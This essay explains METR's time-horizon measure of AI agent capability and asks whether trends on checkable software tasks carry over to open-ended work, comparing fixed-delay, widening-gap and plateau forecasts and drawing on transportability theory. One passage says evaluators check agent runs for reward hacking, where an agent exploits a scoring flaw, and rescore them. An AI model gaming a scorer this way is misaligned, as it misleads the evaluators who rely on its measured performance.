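# Do AI time-horizon trends on checkable tasks carry over to open-ended work?

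## What a time horizon measures, and what makes work hard to verify

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a command line or a web browser, so it can work through a task in many steps. The *time horizon* has been a widely cited measure of what agents can do since 2025. It is the task length, measured by how long a human expert would need, at which a fitted curve predicts that the agent will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates that the horizon of the best available model grew exponentially from about two seconds in 2019 to about a working week in late 2026.

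Forecasters like this trend because, if the horizon keeps doubling every few months, they can extend it to predict when agents will be able to do a month's work, and later a year's. But METR built the trend mostly on software tasks that a program can mark as passed or failed, and much of the work people want to forecast can't be marked this way, such as a research director's choice of the next project. Whether progress on checkable tasks carries over to open-ended work depends partly on what a time horizon measures and partly on what makes some work hard to check.

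### How METR builds the measure

Models start near zero on an ordinary benchmark's fixed set of problems and improve until they score close to 100%, after which the benchmark no longer separates one model from another. METR researcher David Rein recalled in the AXRP podcast episode *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* that comparing models from 2017 with models from 2025 used to mean comparing different tests by intuition. The time humans need to complete a task offered a single scale that could cover all of these tests.

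*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) built that scale from 170 tasks. Sixty-six are single steps that take a developer between one and thirty seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. Another 97 are longer software tasks from a collection called HCAST, which take from a minute to 30 hours. The other seven come from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems rated at eight hours each. In one of these, the agent has to work out how the word representations inside a neural network were scrambled and repair them.

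The human times come mostly from professionals whom METR hired to attempt the tasks. They had about five years of experience on average and generally worked from the same instructions as the agents. For each task, METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which reduces the effect of one very slow attempt. For attempts of one hour and four hours, it gives two hours, while the ordinary average gives two and a half. METR leaves out failed attempts, which were nearly half of the 558 attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench tasks (286 succeeded). For 21 of the HCAST tasks, the researchers estimated the time themselves.

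Next, the agent attempts each task several times. The original paper used about eight attempts per task. The current procedure uses six, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page METR keeps up to date. Each run counts as a success or a failure. For tasks scored on a continuous scale, the researchers set the pass mark at the level human experts reached. They also check the runs for reward hacking, in which an agent earns marks by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, and rescore those runs where necessary.

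With the success rates and the human times in hand, METR fits a logistic curve for each agent, an S-shaped curve that turns the length of a task into a probability of success:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β · (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half. Each time t doubles, the log-odds of success (the natural logarithm of the odds, measured in units called logits) fall by β.

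For example, an agent might have a 50% horizon of two hours and a slope of 0.6 logits per doubling, meaning that its log-odds of success fall by 0.6 each time the task length doubles. At four hours the log-odds are −0.6 and the predicted success rate is about 35%. At eight hours they are −1.2 and the rate is about 23%. The 80% horizon is shorter than two hours. An 80% success rate means odds of four to one, or log-odds of 1.39, and dividing 1.39 by 0.6 gives 2.3 doublings. Halving two hours 2.3 times gives an 80% horizon of about 24 minutes.

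So an agent with a "two-hour horizon" reaches even a modest 80% reliability only on tasks shorter than half an hour. The fivefold gap in this example is typical. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. Because the gap depends only on β, the two horizons double at about the same pace as long as β stays roughly constant from model to model. In their data, the doubling times were 204 and 207 days. Extending the example's curve to 99% success gives a horizon of about 36 seconds. METR does not publish a 99% figure because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could spoil the result.

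The last step is to fit a straight line to the logarithm of each leading model's horizon, plotted against its release date. The slope gives the doubling time, which is how long the best available horizon takes to double.

### From seven months to under four

The first version of the trend ran from a 50% horizon of two seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. The horizon doubled about every seven months (207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days).

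METR soon began to run out of hard tasks. When an agent passes nearly everything in the suite, too few failures remain to show the task length at which its success rate drops to half, so the estimate has to be extrapolated beyond the data. In January 2026 METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and raised the number rated at eight hours or more from 14 to 31, though METR had measured human times for only five of those 31. METR (2026) wrote in its February progress report that it still needed much longer tasks. A month later Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, put the estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 66 hours) and said she did not take the figure literally. In May METR added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

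METR's remedy was a new round of measurements, released on November 20, 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and more open-ended tasks, including tests of judgment on which the models did worse than people. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing The Information, reported a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months, and wrote that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. At that pace the horizon grows about tenfold in a year, compared with a little more than threefold at seven months per doubling.

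| Estimate | Models covered | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues, March 2025 | 2019 to early 2025 | 207 days |
| METR, January 2026 | since 2019 | 196 days |
| METR, January 2026 | since 2023 | 131 days |
| METR, January 2026 | since 2024 | 89 days |
| November 2026 update, as Faisal reported it | frontier models to late 2026 | about 3.6 months (110 days) |

The doubling times in the column depend on the starting year and the choice of tasks, so they don't show a steady acceleration. In January the same data gave anything from 89 to 196 days depending on the starting year, and November's figure is longer than the shortest of these. For models since 2023, METR got 165 days with the old task suite and 131 with the new one, mainly because the estimates for early versions of GPT-4 fell while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. In March 2026 METR corrected a statistical mistake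 that had affected its measurements, so the January figures are provisional. Some press accounts give four months as the original doubling time, but the 2025 paper's headline figure was seven months; four is close to the estimate for models since 2023.

### How firm the numbers are

Estimates of how fast time horizons are growing have held up better under reanalysis than estimates of the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) dropped the assumption that METR knows exactly how long each task takes humans, and carried that uncertainty through to the final results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were much less certain, since a systematic error in human times as large as the usual spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 up or down.

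Some of the likely corrections also move horizons in opposite directions. In ErnestScribbler's analysis, counting the failed human attempts makes tasks look longer and raises horizons by 28% to 47%. In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) guessed that correcting for noise in the human times could lower the strongest models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but it could not rule out anything from no reduction to 60%. It expected 80% horizons to rise by perhaps 20%.

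If METR's tasks are twice as easy for agents as other tasks of the same length, every model's horizon comes out too long by a similar factor, and the slope of the trend line hardly changes. An error that grows with task length would change the slope. ErnestScribbler suggests one possible source of such an error, which is that METR may have had stronger people attempt the harder tasks. Stronger people finish sooner, so the long tasks would look shorter than they are. The public data cannot test this.

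Doubling a time horizon may not represent the same gain in ability everywhere on the scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises in proportion to the logarithm of the time a human needs. He found that difficulty barely rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. In METR's January estimates, the early GPT-4 models have horizons of about three and a half minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, has a horizon of an hour. Models crossed the easy stretch between those releases, which may explain some of the steepness of the trend since 2023. Outside that stretch, Fithian found that the relationship is close to linear, which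 is mildly reassuring for extrapolating from today's much longer horizons.

### What a two-hour horizon does not mean

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a human, not how long the agent works. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Many short problems do not add up to a long task. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems count as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could split them up. METR uses "long task" to mean work like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the previous ones.

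The 50% is an average across tasks of similar length, so the agent's chance on any one of them may be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running the agent again helps an employer only on the tasks with mixed results.

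The horizon also doesn't measure how rare a skill is. Daniel Filan, who hosts the AXRP podcast, pointed out to Rein that multiplying two two-digit numbers by hand and solving a simple differential equation may both take a couple of minutes for people who know how, yet far fewer people know how to solve the equation. Rein replied that METR wants to factor out expertise. He said models could already answer science questions at roughly doctoral level while struggling with errands such as booking a flight, and he hoped that time would capture something closer to the number of actions a task requires. He conceded that the two match only loosely. One of the long tasks, an attack on a modified version of an old cryptographic function, depends more on specialist knowledge than on taking many steps.

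The horizon does not measure the share of jobs that agents can do, either. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so an eight-hour horizon does not mean that agents can do a day's work in any office. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. Most jobs also involve dealing with other people and meeting standards that no algorithm can score.

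Even within software, METR's time horizons compare AI with people who have the relevant skills but have never seen the project. METR suggests thinking of them as new hires or freelance contractors. Someone who has maintained the same code for years knows where things are, what colleagues agreed last month, and which fixes have already failed. Kwa and colleagues measured how much this knowledge matters on a small set of real issues from METR's own code, and found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers. At those ratios, an issue that takes a contractor two hours would take a maintainer about 7 to 24 minutes.

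The agents' results on these issues fitted the contractors' times, but were worse than the agents' horizons predicted when measured against the maintainers' times. A firm that wants an agent to take over two hours of an experienced employee's day is therefore giving it what METR would rate as a much longer task. It is hard to say how much longer, because the ratio ranged from 5 to 18 across a handful of issues in a single organisation. The ratio could also be quite different for a project lasting months, since a newcomer would pick up much of the missing knowledge along the way.

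### Degrees of verifiability

A *verifiable task* is one where a program can check success quickly and cheaply against a fixed criterion. For example, a spreadsheet formula can check whether household accounts match the bank statement. METR's original suites consist entirely of verifiable tasks, partly for convenience. Rein told AXRP that it is really hard to write code that decides whether a piece of creative fiction is any good. His other reasons were that METR worries most about AI systems that are capable at software, cybersecurity and AI research, and that AI developers were concentrating on the same fields.

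Other work needs an expert to check it, but the check is quick. A person fluent in Portuguese and English can read a translated letter and know within minutes whether it is good enough, even though the rule they are applying would be hard to write down. This kind of checking takes much less effort than the work itself, but it needs a skilled person's attention every time, so it becomes a large burden when there are a million letters to check instead of ten.

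Sometimes the result shows only after months. A gardener who prunes an apple tree in winter has to wait for the autumn crop to see whether the cuts were right. By then a late frost or a dry June may also have affected the crop, so the delay makes it harder to tell how much the pruning mattered.

Experts disagree about what counts as success in some kinds of work. One good history teacher may admire how much a syllabus covers, while another complains that it leaves no time to argue about sources. Waiting a year will not settle their disagreement, because they want different things from a history course.

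*Hard-to-verify work* is work that a program cannot check, because its success takes expert judgment to assess, shows only much later, or is in dispute. "Unverifiable" is best kept for work on which no amount of time or expertise would produce an agreed verdict. Much of the work that interests AI forecasters combines several of these difficulties. Newsroom America gives choosing a new research direction as an example of work where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. A researcher may wait years to see where the choice led, and colleagues may still disagree about whether it was worthwhile.

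How verifiable a piece of work is also depends on what is being checked. A computer can check in seconds whether a change to a program passes the existing tests. An experienced colleague has to judge whether the change is written clearly enough for others to build on, and whether it was the right change to make may become clear only when the next version ships. Benchmark designers have to choose one of these questions, and they nearly always choose the first because it costs the least to answer.

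### Long, messy and hard to verify

People who say that real work is harder than benchmarks often conflate three properties: length, messiness and verifiability. Length is how long a task takes a human. *Messiness* is METR's term for features of real work that its tasks tend to lack. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 such features, including novelty, limited resources and an environment that changes while the agent works. They found that agents did worse on messier tasks than on less messy ones of the same length. Verifiability is about who can tell whether the work succeeded, how soon they can tell, and how much effort or money it takes to check.

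A task can have any one of these properties without the others. One of METR's eight-hour tasks is to make a trading simulation run 30 times faster by writing custom code for graphics chips, without breaking anything. It is long, but the instructions are clear and a program can time the result. Choosing between two job applicants from their files might take half an hour. The files stay the same throughout and the instructions are simple, but the employer may need a year to find out whether the choice was good. Getting a crashed website back online while colleagues are still changing its settings is messy, but a program can confirm within seconds that the pages load.

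In ordinary jobs, a project that lasts a year usually has shifting aims and results that are open to argument. METR deliberately separated length from these difficulties in its original tasks by including only long tasks that a program could score. A rising horizon on those tasks is good evidence that agents are coping with longer work, but weaker evidence that they can handle the other difficulties that come with long projects in a normal workplace.

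Poor verifiability also interferes with measuring time horizons. METR has to judge which human attempts succeeded, in order to estimate how long the task takes, and then whether the agent succeeded. It can still do this for a long or messy task, at greater expense. For the history syllabus, someone would first have to choose which teacher's opinion counts. The other teacher would pass different human and agent attempts, so the same agent could get a different time horizon.

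## Three ways of extending the trend to open-ended work

Forecasters can agree on where METR's trend is heading and still disagree by years about when agents will do open-ended work. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, made this point in its review of forecasts for 2025. Some people expect human-level AI late because they think benchmark scores will rise slowly. Others think the scores may rise quickly but are a poor guide to how close human-level AI is. According to Epoch AI, a crucial difference between Eli Lifland, a co-author of the *AI 2027* scenario, and the start-up Mechanize is how good a guide they think the scores are.

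This section compares such views using the *horizon ratio*, which is the time horizon on the benchmark (the *source*) divided by the time horizon on real work (the *target*), at the same date and success rate. If an agent has a 40-hour horizon on METR's tasks but a 75-minute horizon on a company's own work, the ratio is 32.

*Level transfer* assumes that the ratio is one, so a 40-hour horizon on the benchmark means a 40-hour horizon at work. METR does not assume this. In a January note on the limits of its measure, METR (2026) pointed out that all its tasks are self-contained, while most human tasks that last months require collaboration. A three-year horizon could mean that an AI can complete a three-year project with regular feedback from a manager, or that it can do the whole project alone. METR said there was no right answer as to which, because none of its tasks involve back-and-forth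 with a person.

In *The latest AI scaling graph*, published in spring 2025, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and his co-author Ernest Davis went further and argued that the graph's vertical axis hardly makes sense. The time a person needs to count the words in a passage, for example, depends mostly on the passage's length. They thought someone could probably assemble two sets of counting and question-answering tasks, one taking people 30 seconds on average and the other 20 minutes, such that GPT-4 would get half of each right. The same model would then have two horizons, one 40 times the other. They accepted the original paper's caveats but objected to people reading a graph of software tasks as a forecast for AI in general.

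This is a strong objection to level transfer but a weaker one to *rate transfer*, which assumes only that the horizon doubles as fast in the target as in the source, even if the target's horizon is shorter. A constant ratio between the two horizons, like any error that affects every model equally, leaves the doubling time unchanged. But the ratio stays constant only if models improve equally fast in both settings, and Marcus and Davis doubted that they would. They suspected that developers had been generating a lot of extra training data for software benchmarks, which is harder to do in fields where nobody can easily verify the answers.

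### A fixed delay

If rate transfer holds, the ratio stays constant and real work follows the benchmark after a fixed delay:

delay = D × log₂ R

Here D is the doubling time and R is the horizon ratio. A ratio of 32 is five doublings, so with a doubling time of 3.6 months the delay is 18 months. Successors to the agent in the example would therefore reach a 40-hour horizon on the company's work 18 months from now. At this pace, even a ratio of 1,000 would mean a delay of only about three years.

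*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) gave some reasons to expect a short delay. Lifland did not think the remaining step looked very hard, because an agent that can finish long, difficult projects with the help of automatic tests has probably already used many of the skills that vaguer projects need. Jurkovic thought it plausible that training on easily checked tasks would generalise well to other tasks.

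Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, an essay from early 2026, gives a rough estimate of the ratio ("SWE" means software engineering). Its author judged that the 50% horizon on randomly selected internal tasks at AI companies was two or three times shorter than on METR's suite, and that this gap did not seem to be growing rapidly. At 3.6 months per doubling, that is a delay of only four to six months. But this is one researcher's impression, and an AI company's internal tasks are probably more like METR's than most office work is.

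### A widening gap

Now suppose that the horizon on real work doubles only every 7.2 months, half as fast as on the benchmark. Five doublings then take 36 months. By the time real work reaches today's benchmark level of 40 hours, the benchmark has doubled ten times, to 40,960 hours, or about 20 years of full-time work. The ratio has grown from 32 to 1,024. In general, after t months it is

R(t) = R₀ × 2^(t/D₁ − t/D₂)

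where R₀ is today's ratio, D₁ is the doubling time on the benchmark and D₂ is the doubling time on real work. The lag keeps growing as well. Going from 40 to 80 hours takes the benchmark 3.6 months and real work 7.2, so that one doubling adds another 3.6 months to the lag. A forecaster who measured today's ratio correctly but assumed a fixed delay would expect 40-hour real work 18 months too early.

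Redwood Research found a small, fairly stable gap for internal company tasks, but the same essay has some of the best arguments for a widening gap. The author thought that AI systems had quite bad taste and judgment in many fields, and often made poor decisions when the right choice wasn't obvious. He thought these were improving substantially more slowly than their general ability as agents. His tentative explanation was that good judgment comes mostly from pretraining, in which a model learns from a huge body of text, or from further training in the particular field. He estimated that progress in pretraining was perhaps two to three times slower than AI progress overall. If the same ratio applied to time horizons, the horizon for judgment-heavy work would double every 7 to 11 months, and a 32-fold gap would take three to four and a half years to close. He also expected that pretraining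 might advance unusually fast in 2026, which could shrink the problem quickly.

His essay also describes a gap that already seems to have widened on easier tasks. He estimated that the 50% horizon on software tasks that are easy to check and need no new ideas was about 20 times longer than on METR's suite, when he had expected it to be about four times longer. An agent can write its own tests for such a task and correct its work until they pass, so a bad decision along the way rarely ruins the result. He thought horizons on these tasks were already growing faster than exponentially.

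Multiplying his two estimates gives a time horizon 40 to 60 times as long on the most easily checked software tasks as on an AI company's ordinary internal work. Level transfer would therefore produce a much larger error if it started from an agent writing a compiler than if it started from METR's suite.

### A plateau

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) considers a future in which AI progress stalls. It calls this unlikely because every capability the company could measure, including "squishier" ones such as code quality and success on open-ended tasks, "has so far followed the same curve". The philosopher Toby Ord replied that hard-to-verify tasks follow a different curve, with a lower plateau. On his view, scores on the benchmark can keep rising while performance on open-ended work levels off.

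Suppose, for example, that the horizon on the company's work starts at 75 minutes, grows at first almost as fast as the benchmark horizon, and then levels off towards 20 hours. One S-shaped curve that fits is 20 / (1 + 15 × 2^(−t/3.6)), which gives the horizon in hours after t months.

| Months from now | Benchmark | Real work, fixed delay | Real work, widening gap | Real work, plateau at 20 hours |
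|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 hours | 1.25 hours | 1.25 hours | 1.25 hours |
| 7.2 | 160 hours | 5 hours | 2.5 hours | 4.2 hours |
| 18 | 1,280 hours | 40 hours | 7.1 hours | 13.6 hours |
| 36 | 40,960 hours | 1,280 hours | 40 hours | 19.7 hours |

After seven months, a plateau is hard to tell apart from a fixed delay, especially with error bars as wide as METR's. For the first 28 months, open-ended work is further along under a plateau than under a widening gap. A year of rapid progress on open-ended work would be good evidence against a widening gap, but a plateau would still be quite possible.

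This limits how reassuring Anthropic's evidence is. On the most open-ended coding tasks that its staff gave to Claude, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another Claude model judged whether each session had succeeded, and the mix of work may have changed over the period. Even if neither affected the result, all but the slowest curves would rise steeply early on.

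Anthropic itself said that progress could plateau if the judgment that separates a great researcher from a competent one doesn't improve with more computing power and data. Further progress would then need a new idea, such as a different model architecture. Its main reply was that AI systems may become good at judgment after failing at it for a time, as they did with explaining why a joke is funny. It also argued that most AI research is incremental, so automating everything except the choice of direction would still speed it up a great deal. This argument could hold even if Ord is right about the plateau.

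Each forecast depends on more than the doubling time:

| | Fixed delay | Widening gap | Plateau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level | The ratio can be any size, but it stays the same as horizons grow | Today's ratio is only a starting point | Real work levels off below the horizon that the job needs |
| Rate | Both horizons double equally fast | Real work keeps doubling, but more slowly | Doublings on real work take longer and longer, then stop |
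| Mix of tasks | Long projects are no harder to verify than short ones, or this makes no difference to agents | The job can't be finished without the parts on which agents improve slowly | Some essential part of the job stays out of reach, and people can't cheaply supply it |
| Future of training | Gains on checkable tasks carry over fully, or developers find an equally good way to train on the rest | Gains carry over in part, and developers don't make up the difference | Gains stop carrying over, and no new method takes their place |

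The mix of tasks can change with their length, which is easy to overlook. Suppose agents improve equally fast at coding and judgment, but their horizon for judgment is always 32 times shorter. If a company's hour-long tasks are nearly all coding, the ratio of agents' coding horizon to their horizon on the company's work will be close to one when measured on those tasks. If its year-long projects depend on judgment, the ratio will climb towards 32 as agents move on to longer work. Progress on the company's work would seem to slow, even though agents were improving as fast as ever at both skills.

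### What the timeline models allow for

Some timeline models already include a term for the gap between benchmarks and real work. Lifland and Jurkovic forecast the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply. Lifland's central estimate was that such an AI would need a six-month horizon on real work, timed against the best people, but he required a ten-year horizon on METR's tasks, timed in METR's way.

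That is a ratio of 20, but not all of it comes from verifiability. Lifland thought poor feedback was probably the most important difficulty missing from METR's tasks. He also raised the figure because the people METR timed were not the very best and did not know the projects. His 80% interval for the ten-year requirement ran from one month to 1,200 years. Jurkovic required a horizon of only a month and a half on METR's tasks. METR's human testers had a horizon of only about 90 minutes, so he thought agents might overtake people at many coding tasks long before the agents' horizons reached years.

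The time a ratio of 20 adds depends on the shape of the trend. At the 4.5-month doubling time that the two forecasters assumed in April 2025, it adds about 19 months. But Lifland also gave a 45% chance to superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If that growth began from the early-2025 horizon of 15 minutes (at 80% success), doublings would take little more than a month by the time the horizon reached six months, and a ratio of 20 would then add less than five months.

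Lifland put more weight on another model in the same forecast, which lists the obstacles between benchmark tasks and real ones and estimates the time needed to overcome each. One obstacle is working without ready-made tests and with only a vague description of what the project should deliver. Lifland estimated that overcoming it would take 6 months, Jurkovic 3, and professional forecasters at FutureSearch 18.3. At 4.5 months per doubling, those delays correspond to ratios of about 2.5, 1.6 and 17. FutureSearch pointed out that agents working on RE-Bench checked their score 25 to 37 times an hour and human experts about three times, so removing the score might hurt agents more.

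Jurkovic compared the three-month lag he allowed with METR's results on messiness. On tasks longer than an hour, the best success rate on messier tasks was about seven months behind the best rate on less messy ones, and on shorter tasks it was 15 months behind. He allowed a shorter lag partly because he expected agents to have closed much of the gap by the time they could handle very large projects.

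Lifland's two models give similar answers. His allowances for poor feedback, large codebases, parallel projects, company-specific skills and unknown difficulties add up to 17.6 months, which corresponds to a ratio of about 15. But both estimates rely on one person's judgment, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

The AI Futures Project, which Lifland runs with Daniel Kokotajlo and others, published a new model in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). The model has no explicit ratio. Instead, the forecasters choose the horizon on METR's tasks at which an AI could replace a company's entire coding staff, and that choice implicitly includes any gap between those tasks and real work. Kokotajlo wondered whether a one-month horizon at 80% success would be enough or whether a 100-year horizon would be needed. Those horizons are about ten doublings apart, or nearly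 three and a half years at four months per doubling.

In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo cut his time-horizon requirement from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. On a plain exponential with his new four-month doubling time, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. Together with other revisions, it moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland's median moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

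The model treats research taste as a separate ability with its own rate of improvement, rather than extending METR's trend to judgment. Research taste here means skill at choosing research directions and at selecting and interpreting experiments. The forecasters estimated its rate of improvement from how quickly AI systems had passed through the human range on various other measures. The gap between coding and research judgment can therefore widen in the model, but the estimate depends on those other measures being a good guide to taste.

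Thomas Kwa, first author of the original time-horizon paper, thought the AI Futures Project's model was far too sensitive to the horizon trend. Changing how superexponential the trend is could move the model's date for automated coding from 2028 to 2049. He left time horizons out of his own model, described in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). In his model, the share of AI research that AI can do rises along an S-curve with effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by software efficiency.

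In Kwa's model, the slope of that curve determines how quickly better AI turns into automated work. Going from 50% to 99% automation takes about a thousand times more effective compute at the fast end of his range for the slope, and about 240 million times more at the slow end. One of his suggestions for narrowing the range is to use time horizons, perhaps with a correction factor for real work, but he gives no value for the factor.

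Cotra didn't need a gap term for her 2026 forecasts, because they concern the kinds of software tasks in METR's suite. In January she expected a 24-hour horizon by the end of the year, and in March she raised this to more than 100 hours. METR's November estimate of about a working week is well below her March forecast, although it is partly based on new tasks.

She also suggested that real projects might need a shorter horizon than it seems, because most software projects that take many months can be split into pieces of a few weeks. Agents that reliably handle 80-hour tasks might then keep a project of any size moving, with some of them acting as managers. She doubted this would fully work, since splitting up a six-month project cleanly enough might itself be a two-month task.

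None of these models has a plateau of the kind Ord describes. Lifland and Jurkovic gave a 10% chance that doublings would gradually slow down, but set no ceiling. The AI Futures Project's default settings allow AI to automate all coding, and in METR's simpler model the automated share of AI research approaches 100% without reaching it. The height of the ceiling matters a great deal in Kwa's model, where human labour is the bottleneck and automating a share f of the work speeds it up by a factor of 1/(1 − f). Automating 99% of the work would make it 100 times faster, but if the share stopped at 90%, the speedup could never exceed 10 times, however long the benchmark horizon became.

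## When a result measured in one setting holds in another

Lifland, Jurkovic and Kokotajlo each relied on their own judgment to decide how far a result on METR's tasks carries over to real work. Doctors and governments face the same problem when they want to use a treatment that succeeded in a trial elsewhere. Computer scientists, economists and philosophers have worked out what must be true for such a result to carry over, and much of their work applies to AI benchmarks.

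Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, looked for the assumptions that, if true, would justify applying a result from one setting to another. They complained that most earlier writing on the subject instead listed "threats", meaning things that can go wrong when people apply a result in a new setting. They suspected that researchers preferred listing threats because it looks prudent, while stating an assumption invites criticism.

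### From Los Angeles to New York

In their main example, researchers run a randomised trial in Los Angeles and measure the effect of a treatment in every age group. They want to know what it would do in New York, where people are older on average and nobody has run a trial. If the treatment works equally well for people of the same age in both cities, the researchers can keep the result for each age group and weight it by New York's ages:

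P*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) × P*(z), summed over every value of z

Here x is the treatment, y is the outcome and z is age. P stands for probabilities in Los Angeles and P* for probabilities in New York. The term do(x) means the researchers assign the treatment, rather than recording who chose to take it. Older people seek treatment more often, so without random assignment age would distort the comparison. Pearl and Bareinboim call the equation a *transport formula*. They call a result *transportable* if researchers can calculate it for the new population from experiments in the old one and observations of both.

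To show what the formula assumes, they draw a *causal diagram*, in which an arrow runs from each cause to its effects. Arrows run from age to both the treatment and the outcome, and from the treatment to the outcome. They then add a square, called a *selection node*, wherever the cities may differ, with an arrow to the relevant variable. One selection node points to age, but none points to the outcome, because the formula assumes that the treatment works equally well for people of the same age in both cities. If a selection node pointed to every variable, the researchers would have no reason to think that the cities had anything in common, and they couldn't use the trial to estimate the treatment's effect in New York.

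The formula holds if z consists of characteristics measured before treatment that block every path from a selection node to the outcome, once the researchers have fixed the treatment. If z is age, for example, then among people of the same age who get the same treatment, knowing which city they live in doesn't help predict who will recover. Differences in who seeks treatment don't matter, because the trial assigned treatment at random. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013), by the same two researchers, gives a procedure that finds a correct formula for more complicated diagrams whenever one exists.

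Researchers can easily choose the wrong z. Suppose they recorded people's language proficiency but not their age. Proficiency has no effect on the outcome, but it tends to rise with age, and New Yorkers are more proficient. If the two cities have the same mix of ages and New Yorkers learn earlier, the Los Angeles result applies unchanged, and reweighting it by proficiency would introduce an error. If New Yorkers are more proficient because they are older, the result needs adjusting for age. The recorded data could be the same in both cases, so the researchers have to know why New Yorkers are more proficient before they can choose a formula.

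### Treating a benchmark as the trial

Here, x is the AI model, y is success, and z is the features of a task. METR's tests resemble a trial in that METR decides which agent attempts which task. In an office, staff might save the best model for the hardest jobs, which would make it look worse than it is.

Suppose an agent succeeds on 70% of clean tasks and 40% of messy ones. These figures are invented, though METR did find that agents do worse on messier tasks.

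| | Success rate | Share of benchmark | Share of real work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean tasks | 70% | 80% | 30% |
| Messy tasks | 40% | 20% | 70% |
| Overall success | | 64% | 49% |

On the benchmark, where 20% of tasks are messy, the agent's overall success rate is 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 40% = 64%. At work, where 70% are messy, it is 0.3 × 70% + 0.7 × 40% = 49%, even though the agent does equally well on each kind of task in both settings. If its success falls by 0.6 logits each time task length doubles, one doubling would cause about the same drop. The different mix alone would therefore produce a horizon ratio of about 2, and a delay of about three and a half months at the current doubling time.

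Level transfer treats task length as the only z. It holds only if the agent succeeds equally often on benchmark tasks and real tasks that take a person the same time. But length, like language proficiency in the trial, partly stands in for other things. A benchmark task may take a person eight hours because the program is complicated, while an office task may take eight hours because the person spends six of them finding out what the client wants. An agent that codes equally well in both settings could still have very different success rates on the two tasks.

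The formula also needs P*(z), the mix of real work, which is hard to establish for open-ended uses. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) points out that what people type into a language model may depend on their own choices, the model's earlier answers, and the software and workflow around it. A record of past conversations is not enough to predict the next ones. With no information about the mix, we could say only that the agent in the example would succeed on between 40% and 70% of real tasks.

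The mix of tasks can also change in response to the model. Suppose a new model succeeds on 80% of clean tasks and 55% of messy ones. With the same mix of work, success at the company rises from 49% to 62.5%. But if staff start giving the model harder work, so that 90% of its tasks are messy, success rises only to 57.5%. A company that tracks only its overall success rate could then underestimate how much its agents have improved. To predict the overall rate, the success rates on clean and messy tasks should be weighted by the mix that would exist with the new model in use, which Pearl and Bareinboim write as P*(z | do(x)).

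### What reweighting cannot repair

Now suppose half of the company's work, such as negotiating with suppliers, has no counterpart in the benchmark. Clean tasks then make up 15% of all its work and messy tasks 35%. These contribute 0.15 × 70% + 0.35 × 40%, or 24.5 percentage points, to the overall success rate. The agent might fail at everything in the other half or succeed at all of it, so the overall rate could be anything from 24.5% to 74.5%.

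These are bounds in the sense of the economist Charles Manski, who argued for reporting the full range of answers consistent with the data. The range is as wide as the share of work that nobody has measured, so running more benchmark tasks of the same kinds won't narrow it. With the same slope as before, the horizon at work could be anywhere from one-seventh to nearly twice as long as the horizon on the benchmark.

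Further assumptions can narrow the range. If agents do no better on the unfamiliar half than on messy tasks, the upper limit falls to 44.5%. That assumption may be reasonable for negotiating with suppliers, but less so if the unfamiliar half includes a lot of routine filing.

Reweighting also fails when success on the benchmark is defined differently from success at work. Suppose the benchmark counts code that passes its tests, while the employer counts code that a colleague would accept. Then y is a different outcome in the two settings. The 70% and 40% are rates of passing tests, so any weighted average of them is too. In the diagram, a selection node would point directly at y, and no set of task features could block that arrow.

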